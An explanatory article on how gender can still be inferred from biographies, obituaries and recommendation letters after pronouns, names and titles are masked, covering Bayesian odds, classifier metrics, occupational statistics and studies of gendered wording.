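# Implicit gender markers in text after pronouns, names and titles are removed

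## What masking removes and what it leaves

Implicit gender markers are words, phrases or facts that do not state a person's gender but are more common in texts about, or by, one gender. Examples are a career in nursing and a spell in the navy. Explicit gender markers state gender directly, and include pronouns such as "she", titles such as "Mr" and nouns such as "actress". Employers, universities and researchers who want readers to judge a text without regard to gender usually start by masking the explicit markers, which means deleting them or replacing them with neutral words. The residual gender signal is whatever information about gender a reader or a computer model can still recover afterwards.

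### One biography, masked in four steps

Take an invented example:

> Ms. Helen Marsh is a nurse on a children's ward in Ohio. She trained in Cleveland, where she was president of her sorority, and has run the ward's night shift since 2015. Colleagues call her warm and tireless. She lives in Akron with her husband and two sons and sings soprano in a church choir.

Dropping "Ms." changes almost nothing, since "Helen" and six pronouns give the same information. Turning the pronouns into "they", "them" and "their" still leaves the name. Replacing the name with "This person" leaves "sorority", which is about as good as a pronoun, and two nouns that state the gender of somebody else. "Husband" is explicit about the spouse and only a clue (a strong one) about the nurse; "sons" is hardly a clue at all. After a fourth step, which swaps in neutral nouns, the text reads:

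> This person is a nurse on a children's ward in Ohio. They trained in Cleveland, where they were president of their student society, and have run the ward's night shift since 2015. Colleagues call them warm and tireless. They live in Akron with their spouse and two children and sing soprano in a church choir.

Most readers would still guess that the subject is a woman. "Soprano" is nearly conclusive. "Nurse" and the children's ward are weaker evidence for the same guess, as is "warm", which belongs to communal language (words about warmth and care that are stereotypically associated with women). Running the night shift is closer to agentic language (words about achievement and assertiveness that are stereotypically associated with men), so it is slight evidence for a man. Even the mention of a family may be informative, whatever nouns the biography uses.

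Researchers follow roughly these steps but stop at different points. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) deleted first names, "he" and "she" in all their forms, and "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms". Deleting only those words leaves the mentions of Marsh's sorority, husband and sons in the text. Saran and George took all four steps in *Bias Aware AI*, replacing titles with "Mx." and the subject's name with "This person". They used software to find the names, and where it found none they replaced the first two words of the text, because biographies and obituaries nearly always open with the subject's name.

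Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, worried that neutral placeholders would break the grammar, so they used placeholders only for names and changed every male term to its female counterpart. Marsh would remain "she", and a male colleague would become "she" too. The text still contains explicit gender markers, but they no longer vary between applicants. A Swedish study of tweets, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Recapture Norms* (2019), merged "boy" and "girl" into the made-up word "boygirl" and replaced first names with a placeholder, except for names that are also ordinary words, such as "Star".

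The line between explicit and implicit gender markers is partly a convention. De-Arteaga and Alexander, with their colleagues, count first names as explicit, as is usual. Saran and George class them as indirect because English names have a cultural association with gender but no grammatical gender. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) uses a finer division from linguistics. Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning ("mother"), while referential gender is what a pronoun assigns to a particular person. Social gender covers the expectations that lead many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" to picture a woman. A fairly complete list of English words can cover the first two. Cao and Daumé made such a list for titles and gendered nouns, but gave up on removing social cues because these "can exist anywhere".

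The clues that remain also depend on who wrote the text. Some come from the facts of a person's life and how they are described, and others from the writer's habits. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, found that studies of gender bias in language technology differ in whether they examine the gender of the author or of the person described. A reference letter describes the applicant, but its wording may also reflect the referee's gender. In a résumé, the applicant is both subject and writer, and chooses the facts and the verbs. Résumés rarely refer to the applicant as "he" or "she", so masking removes little beyond the name. Online biographies may be written by their subject or by someone else. Many people write their own in the third person, and an outsider usually cannot tell which ones.

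### When masking would be complete

Masking would be complete if the remaining text were equally probable whichever gender the person had. The formal version, which comes from De-Arteaga and colleagues, holds the occupation fixed:

P(text | woman, job) = P(text | man, job)

for every text and every job. Among nurses, in other words, a woman must be exactly as likely as a man to have any given masked biography. Without the "job" in the formula the single word "nurse" would violate it, and a recruiter can hardly do without that word.

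Bayes' rule shows what follows. For a given text and job,

odds of woman after reading = [P(text | woman, job) / P(text | man, job)] × odds of woman before reading.

If masking is complete, the fraction in brackets is 1 and reading the text changes nothing. A gender classifier, a model trained or prompted to guess gender from text, then can't do better in the long run than always guessing the more common gender in that job. If nine nurses in ten are women, guessing "woman" is right nine times in ten even under complete masking. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the result of complete masking as even odds, which is true only for jobs with as many women as men.

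The condition can fail without anyone noticing, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 90% of the nurses in a collection are women, and a mention of spouse and children survives masking in 30% of the women's biographies and 15% of the men's, so the fraction is 2. If a nurse's biography has the mention, the probability that the nurse is a woman rises from 90% to about 95% (from odds of 9:1 to 18:1). The mention reveals information about gender, but the best guess is "woman" with or without it, so the share of correct guesses stays at 90%. In a collection with equal numbers of women and men, the same mention would raise that share from 50% to 57.5%.

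The condition applies to whole texts, so it is stricter than a rule about individual words. "Led" and "family" might each be equally common for both genders but occur together more often for one of them. Researchers cannot check the condition directly, because almost every biography occurs only once and its frequency among women and men cannot be compared. They instead train a classifier to predict gender from the masked texts. If it predicts gender in unseen texts better than chance would explain, some signal remains, but a failure shows only that this classifier did not find any.

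Concept erasure alters a model's internal vectors so that an attribute such as gender can no longer be read from them. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) defines an attribute as hidden if no linear classifier predicts it better than one that ignores the input and uses only the proportions of the labels. *LEACE* (2023) likewise compares predictors with the best constant answer. The 2022 definition covers only linear classifiers, so a more flexible one may still recover the attribute.

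### Accuracy, baselines and AUC

Accuracy is the share of texts the classifier labels correctly. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, points out that it depends on how common each class is in the dataset. Accuracy means little unless it is compared with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender. That baseline is 50% in a balanced sample and 83% in the largest of the three collections that Saran and George used.

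In the letters that Alexander and colleagues collected from a US medical residency programme, 69% concerned men. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 texts with that split, 690 about men and 310 about women, a classifier that gets 500 of the men and 150 of the women right has an accuracy of 65%, which is worse than the 69% from always answering "man". It has still picked up some information about gender from the texts, because it answers "woman" for 48% of the women and only 28% of the men. A classifier that had picked up nothing would answer "woman" about equally often for both. The accuracy figure alone doesn't show this difference, since answering "man" at random about 90% of the time, without reading the texts, would also give about 65%.

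| Method | Accuracy | Men correct | Women correct | Macro recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "man" | 69% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.41 |
| Blind guess, "man" 89.5% of the time | 65% | 89.5% | 10.5% | 50% | 0.47 |
| Classifier that uses the text | 65% | 72% | 48% | 60% | 0.60 |

The last two columns are macro-averaged scores, which average the separate scores for women and men so that the larger group does not dominate. Recall for women is the share of women whom the classifier labels as women. Precision is the share of its "woman" labels that are right, here 150 of 340. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.46 for the women and 0.74 for the men. Opitz shows that with two classes any blind guess has an expected macro recall of exactly one half, whatever the split. Blind guessing reaches a macro F1 of at most 0.5, and less when the guesses don't match the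 real proportions, as in the first two rows.

Macro F1 can also mislead because the name covers two formulas. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, and the other averages precision and recall across classes, then combines the averages. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that the results can differ by as much as 0.5. They recommend the first formula because the second makes classifiers with lopsided errors look better than they are. For the classifier in the table, both formulas give the same score to two decimal places.

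AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen woman's text gets a higher "woman" score than a randomly chosen man's, so it needs no cut-off between "woman" and "man". *LxCIM* (2025) explains that 0.5 corresponds to random scoring and 1 to perfect separation. Suppose two women score 0.45 and 0.30 and three men score 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. With a cut-off at 0.5, the classifier labels all five people as men, and its accuracy only matches the majority baseline of 60%. But the woman scores higher in five of the six possible woman-man pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The nurses above are a similar case, where the signal was real but too weak to change any guess.

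AUC also stays stable when the class proportions change, as *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) found across six models, so it is easier to compare between balanced and unbalanced samples. It does not show how many people a classifier would get wrong at the cut-off used in practice. The measures in this group test the condition for complete masking only if the researcher computes them within each job or balances the genders within jobs. Otherwise, in a sample that mixes nurses and surgeons, a classifier can get a high AUC just by recognising the nurses.

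### Where the gender labels come from

All of these scores compare a guess with a label. In the residency letters, the label is self-reported, since applicants had described themselves as "male" or "female" on a form. Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, asks researchers to state how they assigned gender, and prefers self-identification where it is available. But Larson also asks what transgender people did when a form offered only two options, and whether some declined to answer. *Much Ado About Gender* (2023), a review of research on search and recommendation systems, likewise notes that people can report their own gender and still end up in a wrong category.

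Few collections of web text include people's self-reported gender, so researchers infer it by counting pronouns. Saran and George labelled a biography male if it had more masculine than feminine pronouns, and female if it had more feminine ones. The method is practical for hundreds of thousands of texts. It can mislabel a woman whose obituary dwells on her husband's career, and it has no label for somebody whose biography uses "they". When people wrote their own biographies, they probably chose the pronouns themselves, so the method comes close to self-report.

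In experiments with fictitious résumés, the experimenter assigns gender by choosing a name. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with such résumés, varying names that signalled gender and race and keeping everything else the same. Because there is no real applicant, the gender label is what the employer is supposed to infer. Without the name, the "women's" and "men's" versions are identical, so the condition for complete masking holds by construction. Such an experiment can therefore measure the effect of an explicit marker but not the effects of implicit ones.

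Gender labels can also be circular. Larson describes a study in which researchers selected female and male Twitter users partly through sororities, fraternities and hygiene products, then tried to predict gender from the same users' tweets. A classifier that does well on such data may only be recovering the researchers' selection rule.

Devinney and colleagues surveyed 176 papers on gender bias. To identify gender, 52 used pronouns, 46 used word lists and 29 used first names, with some papers using more than one of these. In 159 of the 176, the only categories were men and women. Later work still uses only these two categories, sometimes for lack of data. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) does so because it compares its results with official US employment statistics, which cover only two genders. Accuracy or AUC on two-way labels therefore measures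 how well a model separates women from men, but not whether a masked text still reveals that its subject is non-binary or changed pronouns mid-career.

The masking steps are also specific to English. Finnish has a single third-person pronoun, *hän*, so a Finnish biography has no "he" or "she" to remove. Arabic marks gender in the forms of words, so a word list built for English would miss much of the explicit gender marking. According to *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025), about 68% of multilingual bias studies still represent gender only as male or female, and 17% include non-binary people.

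## Occupations, family roles and activities as clues to gender

Most of what remains in Helen Marsh's masked biography is facts about her job, ward, family and choir. None of these facts specifies her gender, but each makes one gender more likely, because women and men hold different jobs and biographers pick out different parts of their lives.

### What an occupation reveals

De-Arteaga and colleagues hold the job fixed when they define complete masking, but the job is often the best clue in the text to a person's gender. By Bayes' rule, knowing the job multiplies the odds that the person is a woman by P(job | woman) / P(job | man). For a worker picked at random in the United States, official statistics give the resulting odds directly. The table uses 2025 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which average eleven months because the government shutdown prevented data collection in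 October (Institute for Women's Policy Research [IWPR], 2026).

| Occupation | Share of women | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Preschool and kindergarten teachers | 97.1% | 33 to 1 for a woman |
| Registered nurses | 87.3% | 6.9 to 1 for a woman |
| Secondary school teachers | 56.5% | 1.3 to 1 for a woman |
| Lawyers | 42.9% | 1.3 to 1 for a man |
| Surgeons | 25.9% | 2.9 to 1 for a man |
| Aircraft pilots and flight engineers | 7.0% | 13 to 1 for a man |
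| Electricians | 3.5% | 28 to 1 for a man |
| Carpenters | 3.1% | 31 to 1 for a man |

The word "electrician" indicates a person's gender almost as clearly as a pronoun does, while "lawyer" indicates almost nothing about it. Among teachers, women make up 57% in secondary schools, 79% in elementary and middle schools, and 97% in preschools, so a text that mentions the pupils' ages reveals more about a teacher's gender than one that doesn't.

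The odds in the table apply to the US workforce, where the numbers of women and men are roughly equal. They would be lower in a collection that is mostly about men. In the largest collection that Saran and George used, 83% of the biographies are about men, so before reading a biography, the odds that it is about a woman are about 0.2 to 1. If "nurse" multiplied those odds by 6.9 as well, the result would be 1.4 to 1, a probability of only 58%.

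A clue can point towards women even when most of the people it describes are men. In the US, 34% of musicians and singers are women. In a collection where 17% of all subjects are women, a job with that share would multiply the odds that a subject is a woman by about two and a half.

### How weak clues combine

Few facts are as telling as "electrician". Suppose a masked text contains five clues, each 1.5 times as likely in a woman's text as in a man's. One of them alone turns even odds into 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If the clues are independent, their ratios multiply:

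1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 7.6.

The odds that the person is a woman are now 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%, about the same as for "registered nurse" alone. A reader could find nothing in the text that looks like a statement about gender and still have good grounds for a guess.

That text is a favourable case because all five clues point the same way. More realistically, each clue might appear in 60% of women's texts and 40% of men's. The presence of a clue then multiplies the odds that the text is a woman's by 1.5, and its absence divides them by 1.5. Only 8% of women's texts would contain all five clues. A reader who guesses "woman" whenever at least three are present would be right 68% of the time. With 25 clues of the same strength and a threshold of 13, the reader would be right about 85% of the time. Longer texts should therefore be harder to mask, other things being equal.

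The multiplication works only if the clues are independent within each gender, so that the presence of one doesn't change the probability of another among women or among men. Facts about a person's life are rarely independent in this way. Suppose "navy" and "fleet" each appear in 15% of texts about men and 10% of texts about women. Each word alone favours a man by 1.5 to 1, so multiplying gives 2.25 to 1 for a text that contains both. But if 80% of texts with "navy" also contain "fleet", regardless of the person's gender, the pair appears in 12% of texts about men and 8% of texts about women, which is still 1.5 to 1. Once a reader has seen "navy", "fleet" adds no further evidence of gender, because both words come from the same naval career.

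In general, the second clue contributes only the ratio that remains after the first one is known:

P(A and B | man) / P(A and B | woman) = [P(A | man) / P(A | woman)] × [P(B | A, man) / P(B | A, woman)].

A classifier that multiplies anyway becomes overconfident. Logistic regression is a standard method that adds up a weight for each word and converts the total into a probability. It avoids much of this overconfidence by fitting all the weights together, so that words with overlapping information split the weight between them. A word's weight therefore depends on which other words are in the model, and does not measure how informative the word would be alone.

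### A test on biographies and obituaries

In a student technical report from the University at Buffalo, with Kenneth Joseph as adviser, Saran and George tested how well such clues indicate gender in English biographical text. They used two sets of Wikipedia biographies and one of *New York Times* obituaries, which they masked in three cumulative steps: first titles, then pronouns, then names and gendered nouns.

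Saran and George tried to recover gender with three models. The simplest was a "bag of words", a logistic regression on word frequencies that ignores word order. The second was BERT, a 2018 language model that takes context into account, which they trained further on labelled biographies. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it processed only the opening of most of the longer texts. They did not train the third, Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2, for the task, but prompted it for the person's gender and an explanation.

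In the table, the first figure in each pair is the accuracy on lightly masked text and the second is the accuracy after all three steps.

| Collection | Texts | Average words | Always "man" | Bag of words | BERT | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBios | 728,321 | 117 | 83% | 91.1% → 86.5% | 92.3% → 88.2% | 95.2% → 82.8% |
| Wikipedia biographies | 99,994 | 458 | 70% | 94.7% → 92.7% | 93.2% → 87.7% | not reported |
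| *New York Times* obituaries | 26,661 | 762 | 82% | 93.5% → 89.2% | 96.5% → 96.4% | 97.9% → 86.5% |

Saran and George give no accuracies for the second step, and they describe the first once as removing only titles and once as removing pronouns too. They had probably already removed the pronouns, at least for the two trained models, because the gender labels came from counting pronouns and a classifier given those pronouns should have scored close to 100%. LLaMA-2's first figures may come from unmasked text, since Saran and George's commentary describes it that way.

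The baseline of always answering "man" is wrong for 17% of the WikiBios texts. After full masking, the bag of words is wrong for 13.5%, which removes about a fifth of the baseline errors, and BERT removes about 30%. An accuracy of 86.5% on WikiBios is therefore much less impressive than it looks. The strongest evidence of a residual signal comes from the longer Wikipedia biographies, which have the lowest baseline and where the bag of words removes three-quarters of the errors. Length probably helps, as the arithmetic of weak clues predicts, but it isn't the only factor, since the bag of words removes only 40% of the baseline errors on the obituaries, which are the longest texts.

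LLaMA-2 scored 82.8% on fully masked WikiBios, no better than the 83% from always answering "man". Saran and George call its score "well above chance", which is true only if chance means 50%. The model may still have picked up some information, but only separate scores for women and men would show this, and the report doesn't give them. The comparison also puts LLaMA-2 at a disadvantage relative to the two trained models, which could learn from their training data that most subjects were men. On the obituaries, LLaMA-2 beat the baseline by 4.5 points.

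The model is old, and a current one would probably recover more, but some of that would not come from implicit markers. Wikipedia is a standard source of training data, so a language model may identify a well-known subject from the career alone and draw on training data for the person's gender.

Oddly, removing names and gendered nouns from the obituaries lowered the bag-of-words model's score by more than four points but BERT's by only a tenth of a point. Perhaps the first paragraphs of an obituary, which say what the person was known for, are unusually revealing of gender, or perhaps the software that searched for names missed many of them. LLaMA-2's explanations are a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

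### The words and reasons behind the guesses

In the bag-of-words model, the strongest words for women were "actress", "women", "female", "married" and "woman". "Husband", "breast cancer", "daughter", "mother", "singer", "feminist" and "nurse" had smaller weights. For men, "wife" was by far the strongest, followed by "actor", "army", "men", "footballer", "served", "Harvard", "heart attack", "university", "navy" and "world war". The third masking step would replace several of these words, which are explicit gender markers. "Wife" tops the men's list because it usually refers to the subject's spouse, and most married people in these texts have a spouse of the other gender.

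The words on the women's list are often about family and health, and those on the men's list about institutions and careers. Saran and George found a similar split in BERT using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word pushed a prediction one way or the other. They sorted the 20 most influential words in each of 200 obituaries by subject, before names and gendered nouns were removed. Words about relationships made up 34% of the influential words for women and 18% for men, and health words 19% and 8%. Academic and military words made up 7% for women and 22% for men. Occupations were common for both, at 29% and 41%.

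In one biography, "engineering" and "research" pushed BERT's prediction towards male, and "hospital" pushed it towards female. These patterns reflect both the lives people led and what obituary writers chose to mention, and the SHAP figures cannot separate the two.

LLaMA-2 gave its reasons in words. Saran and George took 1,200 of its explanations for masked texts and had software sort them into six groups by vocabulary:

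- Occupational stereotypes were the largest group, at 28%. One explanation treated a farmer who became a senator as following a traditionally masculine path.
- Leftover names made up 21%. The masking software often missed names with several parts and names from outside the Western world.
- Time and place accounted for 19%, where the era and location suggested a man or a woman.
- The pronoun "they" accounted for 12%. LLaMA-2 took the neutral pronoun itself as a sign of a man.
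- Family language made up 11%, including phrases such as "the couple" and "first marriage".
- Institutions that had mostly male members made up 9%.

The second group weakens the main result. If a fifth of the explanations rely on names that the masking should have removed, some of the accuracy after step three comes from faulty masking rather than biographical details. Some of the reasoning is also bad. In one case, LLaMA-2 argued that "Saldivar" is more common among males, though it is a surname. The percentages are also only a rough guide, because the researchers fixed the number of groups at six in advance and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer.

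Other explanations were sensible, such as LLaMA-2's inference that someone who played in the Russian second division was probably a man because women's football is less common there. A bag-of-words model could learn this only if its training set included enough Russian footballers. A language model can draw on its earlier training, so balancing the biographies used for this task would not prevent the inference.

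### Neutral words that take over

Replacing a gendered noun does not always remove its signal. After Saran and George changed both "actor" and "actress" to "performer", the new word had a weight of −6.5, compared with −26.3 for "actress" (negative weights indicate women). "Consort", which replaced words for a spouse, also indicated women, at −9.7, and "child", which replaced "son" and "daughter", did so slightly, at −2.1.

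When "performer" replaces both "actress" and "actor", the remaining clue to gender is how often the word appears in women's and men's biographies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6% of women's biographies contain "actress" and 3% of men's contain "actor". Before masking, "actress" identifies the subject as a woman. After masking, "performer" appears in 6% of women's biographies and 3% of men's, so seeing it still doubles the odds that the subject is a woman. Saran and George explain that the classifier learns the substitution and treats the neutral word as a stand-in for the old one, but that can't be quite right, because "performer" stands in for both words.

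Before masking, "wife" is strong evidence that a biography's subject is a man, and "husband" that the subject is a woman. Replacing both with one neutral word removes that distinction but still shows that the writer mentioned a spouse, which is apparently more common in women's biographies. The replacement therefore reduces a nearly conclusive clue to a moderate one. The clue would disappear only if the neutral word were equally common in biographies of men and women.

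A classifier has to be trained on masked text to learn what the new words signal. On fully masked WikiBios, a bag-of-words classifier trained on fully masked text scored 86.5%, and one trained on lightly masked text scored 84.4%, although the report's commentary says the opposite. The exact weights are less reliable than the general pattern. The report's text gives "wife" a weight of +37.6 for men, but one of its tables lists "wife" under women at −11.8, which is the weight for "husband". "Performer" also has a second, slightly positive weight that the report doesn't explain.

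### Second-order proxies

Some words in the obituaries predicted men for no obvious reason. Two of the strongest were "air" and "world". Saran and George suspected that both were second-order proxies, words that have no link to gender themselves but help predict it because of the phrases they appear in. To check, they extracted every use of each word, along with the ten words on either side, and counted the phrases.

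They report the results as ratios of raw counts. Military phrases with "air", such as "air force", "air corps" and "air raid", occur 1,174 times in men's obituaries and 21 times in women's, or 56 to 1. That exaggerates the contrast, because the collection has about 4.6 obituaries of men for every one of a woman. Shares of each word's uses make a fairer comparison:

| Word and type of phrase | Men's obituaries | Women's obituaries |
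|---|---|---|
| "air", all uses | 1,847 | 214 |
| in a military phrase | 64% | 10% |
| in a listed neutral phrase, such as "fresh air" | 8% | 44% |
| "world", all uses | 2,214 | 317 |
| in a war phrase | 56% | 8% |
| in a sports phrase | 10% | 19% |
| in a listed neutral phrase, such as "around the world" | 5% | 25% |

Military phrases account for all of the association between "air" and men, a stronger result than the raw ratios suggest. If the counts cover the whole collection, the word occurs about 8.4 times per 100 men's obituaries and 4.5 times per 100 women's. Without the military phrases, the figures are 3.1 and 4.0, so the remaining uses are slightly more common in women's obituaries.

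"World" follows the same pattern, though the war figures may count some uses twice. The report lists 631 uses of "world war" in men's obituaries and separately lists 608 uses of "World War I" and "World War II" combined. If the 631 uses include the 608, the shares fall to about 28% for men and 4% for women, but the relative gap stays about the same.

The sports phrases, however, lean slightly towards women as a group. Saran and George read their ratio of 3.7 to 1 as a second male pattern, but the ratio for the whole collection is higher, at 4.6 to 1. Within the group, "World Series" leans towards men and "world record" towards women.

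A list of forbidden words works badly because of second-order proxies. Nobody would put "air" on such a list, and deleting it everywhere would damage "fresh air" and "on the air", which don't suggest a man. Saran and George recommend removing only the military phrase that contains the word, although this also deletes a fact about the person's career. Activities outside work can also be proxies, including the hobbies on résumés that researchers have tested in Singapore.

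### The male default

LLaMA-2's association of "they" with men resembles a bias found in people. In *Biased inferences about gender from names*, Gardner and Brown-Schmidt (2024) gave US participants short openings about everyday activities, such as walking the dog, and asked them to finish the next sentence. When the opening gave only the character's surname, 82% of completions used "he", 8% used "she", and the rest used neither pronoun.

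Because some of those participants may have used "he" for a person of any gender, a second experiment asked new participants, after a delay, what gender each character had been. With surnames only, 80% of the answers were "male" and 13% "female". A surname alone is not perfectly neutral, because English speakers refer to men by surname more often than to women, but the bias toward men also appeared with first names. Other people had rated these names from masculine to feminine, and "she" became more common than "he" only once a name was rated somewhat feminine, not at the midpoint. The bias was weaker but still present in paragraph-long stories that repeated the name.

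Occupations do not cancel the male default either. In an experiment by Boyce and colleagues, described by Gardner and Brown-Schmidt, people estimated that 49% of bakers are women, but others who continued a story about a baker wrote "she" only about 30% of the time. People's estimates of who does which job are generally close to official figures, so ignorance of the labour market does not explain the gap. Habit may explain part of it. *Boys Write About Boys* (2019), which is about children's reading, cites an analysis by Johns and Dye of adult books and of film and television subtitles, in which 59% to 62% of the names were male, with little change over 200 years.

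In Bayesian terms, a reader with a male default starts from odds that favour a man. If those odds are 2 to 1, the clues in a masked text must be more than twice as likely for a woman as for a man before the reader guesses "woman". Readers of masked text will therefore mistake more women for men than men for women, even when the text itself is balanced between the genders.

The evidence for language models is mixed. *DAIQ* (2025), which audited whether models infer personal attributes from users' questions, found that the models associated nursing and caregiving with women, and investing, accounting and software with men. It describes a "weak male default" where explicit cues were missing.

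*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* found the opposite tilt, toward women, in OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The prompts asked for a story about a worker and gave an occupation and an education level but no gender. For all but the most male-dominated of 15 occupations, the model wrote about women more often than their share of the US workforce would suggest. The tilt grew with each stage of the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, until the odds of a female character were 3.1 times those in the raw model. Mentioning a university degree in the prompt doubled the odds of a female character. The researchers could not find the cause in the first set of assistant training examples, where female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men.

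Occupation was still by far the strongest influence. Compared with an artist, the odds of a female character were 8.2 times as high for a secretary and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. The odds for a secretary were therefore more than a thousand times those for a carpenter, compared with about 350 times in the US workforce. OLMo 3 seems to lean towards female characters overall and to exaggerate the real gender differences between occupations, so a male default in one model is a poor guide to how another will fill in a missing gender.

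### When the occupation outweighs an explicit marker

An occupation may be a strong enough clue to matter even when the text states the person's gender. *Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026) tested this in Dutch. The researchers trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words. BERT represents each word in a sentence as a vector, a list of 768 numbers that depends partly on the surrounding words. The researchers collected vectors for words with an obvious gender, such as the Dutch for "king" and "queen", and found the boundary that best separated the male words from the female ones. By the later stages of training, this boundary put about 92% of the words on the correct side.

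They then generated 5,148 short sentences such as "The woman is a plumber" and looked at the job title's vector. If the model had used the subject of the sentence, the vector should fall on the female side when the subject is a woman. The vector matched the subject's gender in 82.5% of sentences that fitted the stereotype, meaning that most people in that job share the subject's gender, and in 43.7% of the others.

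Many Dutch job titles have a neutral form, historically the male one, and a female form with a suffix, such as *directeur* and *directrice* for "director". Splitting the results by form shows that the subject mattered little. The table converts Klein and colleagues' accuracies into the share of sentences where the job title was classified as male.

| Subject and form of the title | Jobs held mostly by men | Jobs held mostly by women |
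|---|---|---|
| Man, neutral title | 93% | 40% |
| Woman, neutral title | 91% | 40% |
| Woman, title with female suffix | 17% | 3% |

With a neutral title, the result depended almost entirely on the occupation. Changing the subject from "man" to "woman" moved it by two percentage points in one type of job and not at all in the other. The results also show a male default, since neutral titles for men's jobs fell on the male side more than 90% of the time, while those for women's jobs fell on the female side only 60% of the time. The suffix had a large effect, but it is part of the job title, so the model could use it without the rest of the sentence. Removing "the woman" from such sentences would hardly change how this model represents the job.

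That result may not carry over to larger models. The original English BERT was trained on more than a hundred times as much text as this model. The test sentences were only a few words long. Klein and colleagues examined only one word's vector along one direction, so the model may have stored the subject's gender elsewhere, for instance in the vector for "woman". They also did not test whether the model would then choose the wrong pronoun.

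## How women and men in the same job are described

If everyone being compared is a nurse, the word "nurse" gives no clue to gender. Within a single job, many of the remaining clues are in the wording, such as the qualities a referee praises or the verbs an applicant uses for routine work. The evidence comes mainly from reference letters and CVs.

### Praise and doubt in letters for medical faculty

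*Exploring the color of glass* (Trix and Psenka, 2003) analysed 312 recommendation letters that a large American medical school received between 1992 and 1995 for people it later hired. Of these, 89 were for women, 222 for men and one for a couple. At least 85% of the writers were men.

Trix and Psenka developed some of their categories as they read. "Doubt raisers" are phrases that could make an employer hesitate, including criticism, hedges ("he appears to be"), faint praise and irrelevant remarks (the applicant was "quite close to my wife"). "Grindstone" adjectives, such as "hardworking" and "thorough", praise effort. A "letter of minimal assurance" lacks a basic element, such as detail about the applicant's record. The last column of the table shows how much each feature changes the odds that a letter is about a woman or a man.

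| Feature of the letter | Letters for women | Letters for men | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Compassionate" or "relates well to patients and staff" | 16% | 4% | 4 to 1 for a woman |
| Minimal assurance | 15% | 6% | 2.5 to 1 for a woman |
| At least one doubt raiser | 24% | 12% | 2 to 1 for a woman |
| Grindstone adjective | 34% | 23% | 1.5 to 1 for a woman |
| "Successful" | 3% | 7% | 2.3 to 1 for a man |
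| A title other than "Dr", such as "Chief Resident" | 3% | 12% | 4 to 1 for a man |
| "Accomplishment" or "achievement" | 3% | 13% | 4.3 to 1 for a man |

Some of these ratios are large, but the features are missing from most letters. A reader who guessed "woman" whenever a letter contained a doubt raiser, and "man" otherwise, would correctly identify 24% of the women and 88% of the men, a macro recall of 56%. The ratios are also probably too high, because Trix and Psenka chose some of the words after noticing the contrast in these same letters.

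A subtler difference was how often the letters repeated certain words. About half the letters for each gender mentioned "research" at least once, but among those, 62% of the men's letters and 35% of the women's mentioned it again. Similar shares of men's and women's letters used "standout" adjectives such as "superb" and "outstanding", but the letters that did averaged 2.0 of them for men and 1.5 for women. A classifier that records only whether a word occurs would miss both patterns.

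Trix and Psenka also compared the nouns that followed "her" and "his" in equal numbers of letters about women and men. The most common groups were "her training", "her teaching" and "her application" for women, and "his research", "his skills and abilities" and "his career" for men. Replacing the pronouns with "their" would not remove these nouns.

The study only partly controls for job. The new faculty worked in 37 specialties, and Trix and Psenka gave up on grouping the specialties because physicians could not agree on the categories. If more of the women went into clinical or teaching posts, the letters would differ even if every referee were fair. The 89 letters about women also describe only about 30 people, at about three letters each, so one unusual applicant can affect several letters.

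### Counting agentic and communal words

For *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (2009), Madera, Hebl and Martin used software to count words in 624 letters about 194 applicants for eight junior posts in one US psychology department. The software counted communal adjectives, such as "kind", "helpful" and "warm", and agentic ones, such as "confident", "ambitious" and "independent". It also counted two broader groups, one of references to other people and one of words about thinking, acting and achieving.

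The statistical model accounted for similarities among letters about the same applicant and controlled for the applicant's publications, honours, teaching, and years of graduate and postdoctoral work. Letters for women still contained more communal adjectives and more references to other people, while letters for men contained more agentic adjectives. Use of the broader group of agentic words did not differ between letters for women and men.

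Gender explained 7% of the variation in a combined communal score and 3% in a combined agentic score. If the scores follow bell curves, these figures correspond to AUCs of about 0.65 and 0.60. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so a referee who calls an applicant warm is about as likely as any other referee to call the applicant confident.

Word counts are a crude measure of how a letter comes across. Communal adjectives made up 0.69% of the text, or three or four words in a 500-word letter, so one extra word such as "kind" noticeably changes the percentage. The software also counts "conscientious" whether it describes the applicant or the applicant's assistant. When three people rated how agentic and communal the descriptions were, their ratings correlated only weakly with the counts (0.12 to 0.19).

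Madera and colleagues then replaced the names and pronouns and asked six psychology professors to rate how hireable each applicant seemed. Ratings were about 0.4 points lower on a nine-point scale for each standard deviation increase in a letter's communal score. Agentic wording had no detectable effect, and women and men received similar ratings overall. The letters were real and differed in more than their communal wording, so a less obvious weakness in the more communal letters could explain part of the result.

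### Word lists for job advertisements

In *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*, Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011) applied similar word lists to job advertisements, which describe a post rather than a person. They built the lists from earlier research on stereotypes, and counted "leader", "competitive" and "dominant" as masculine and "support", "understand" and "interpersonal" as feminine.

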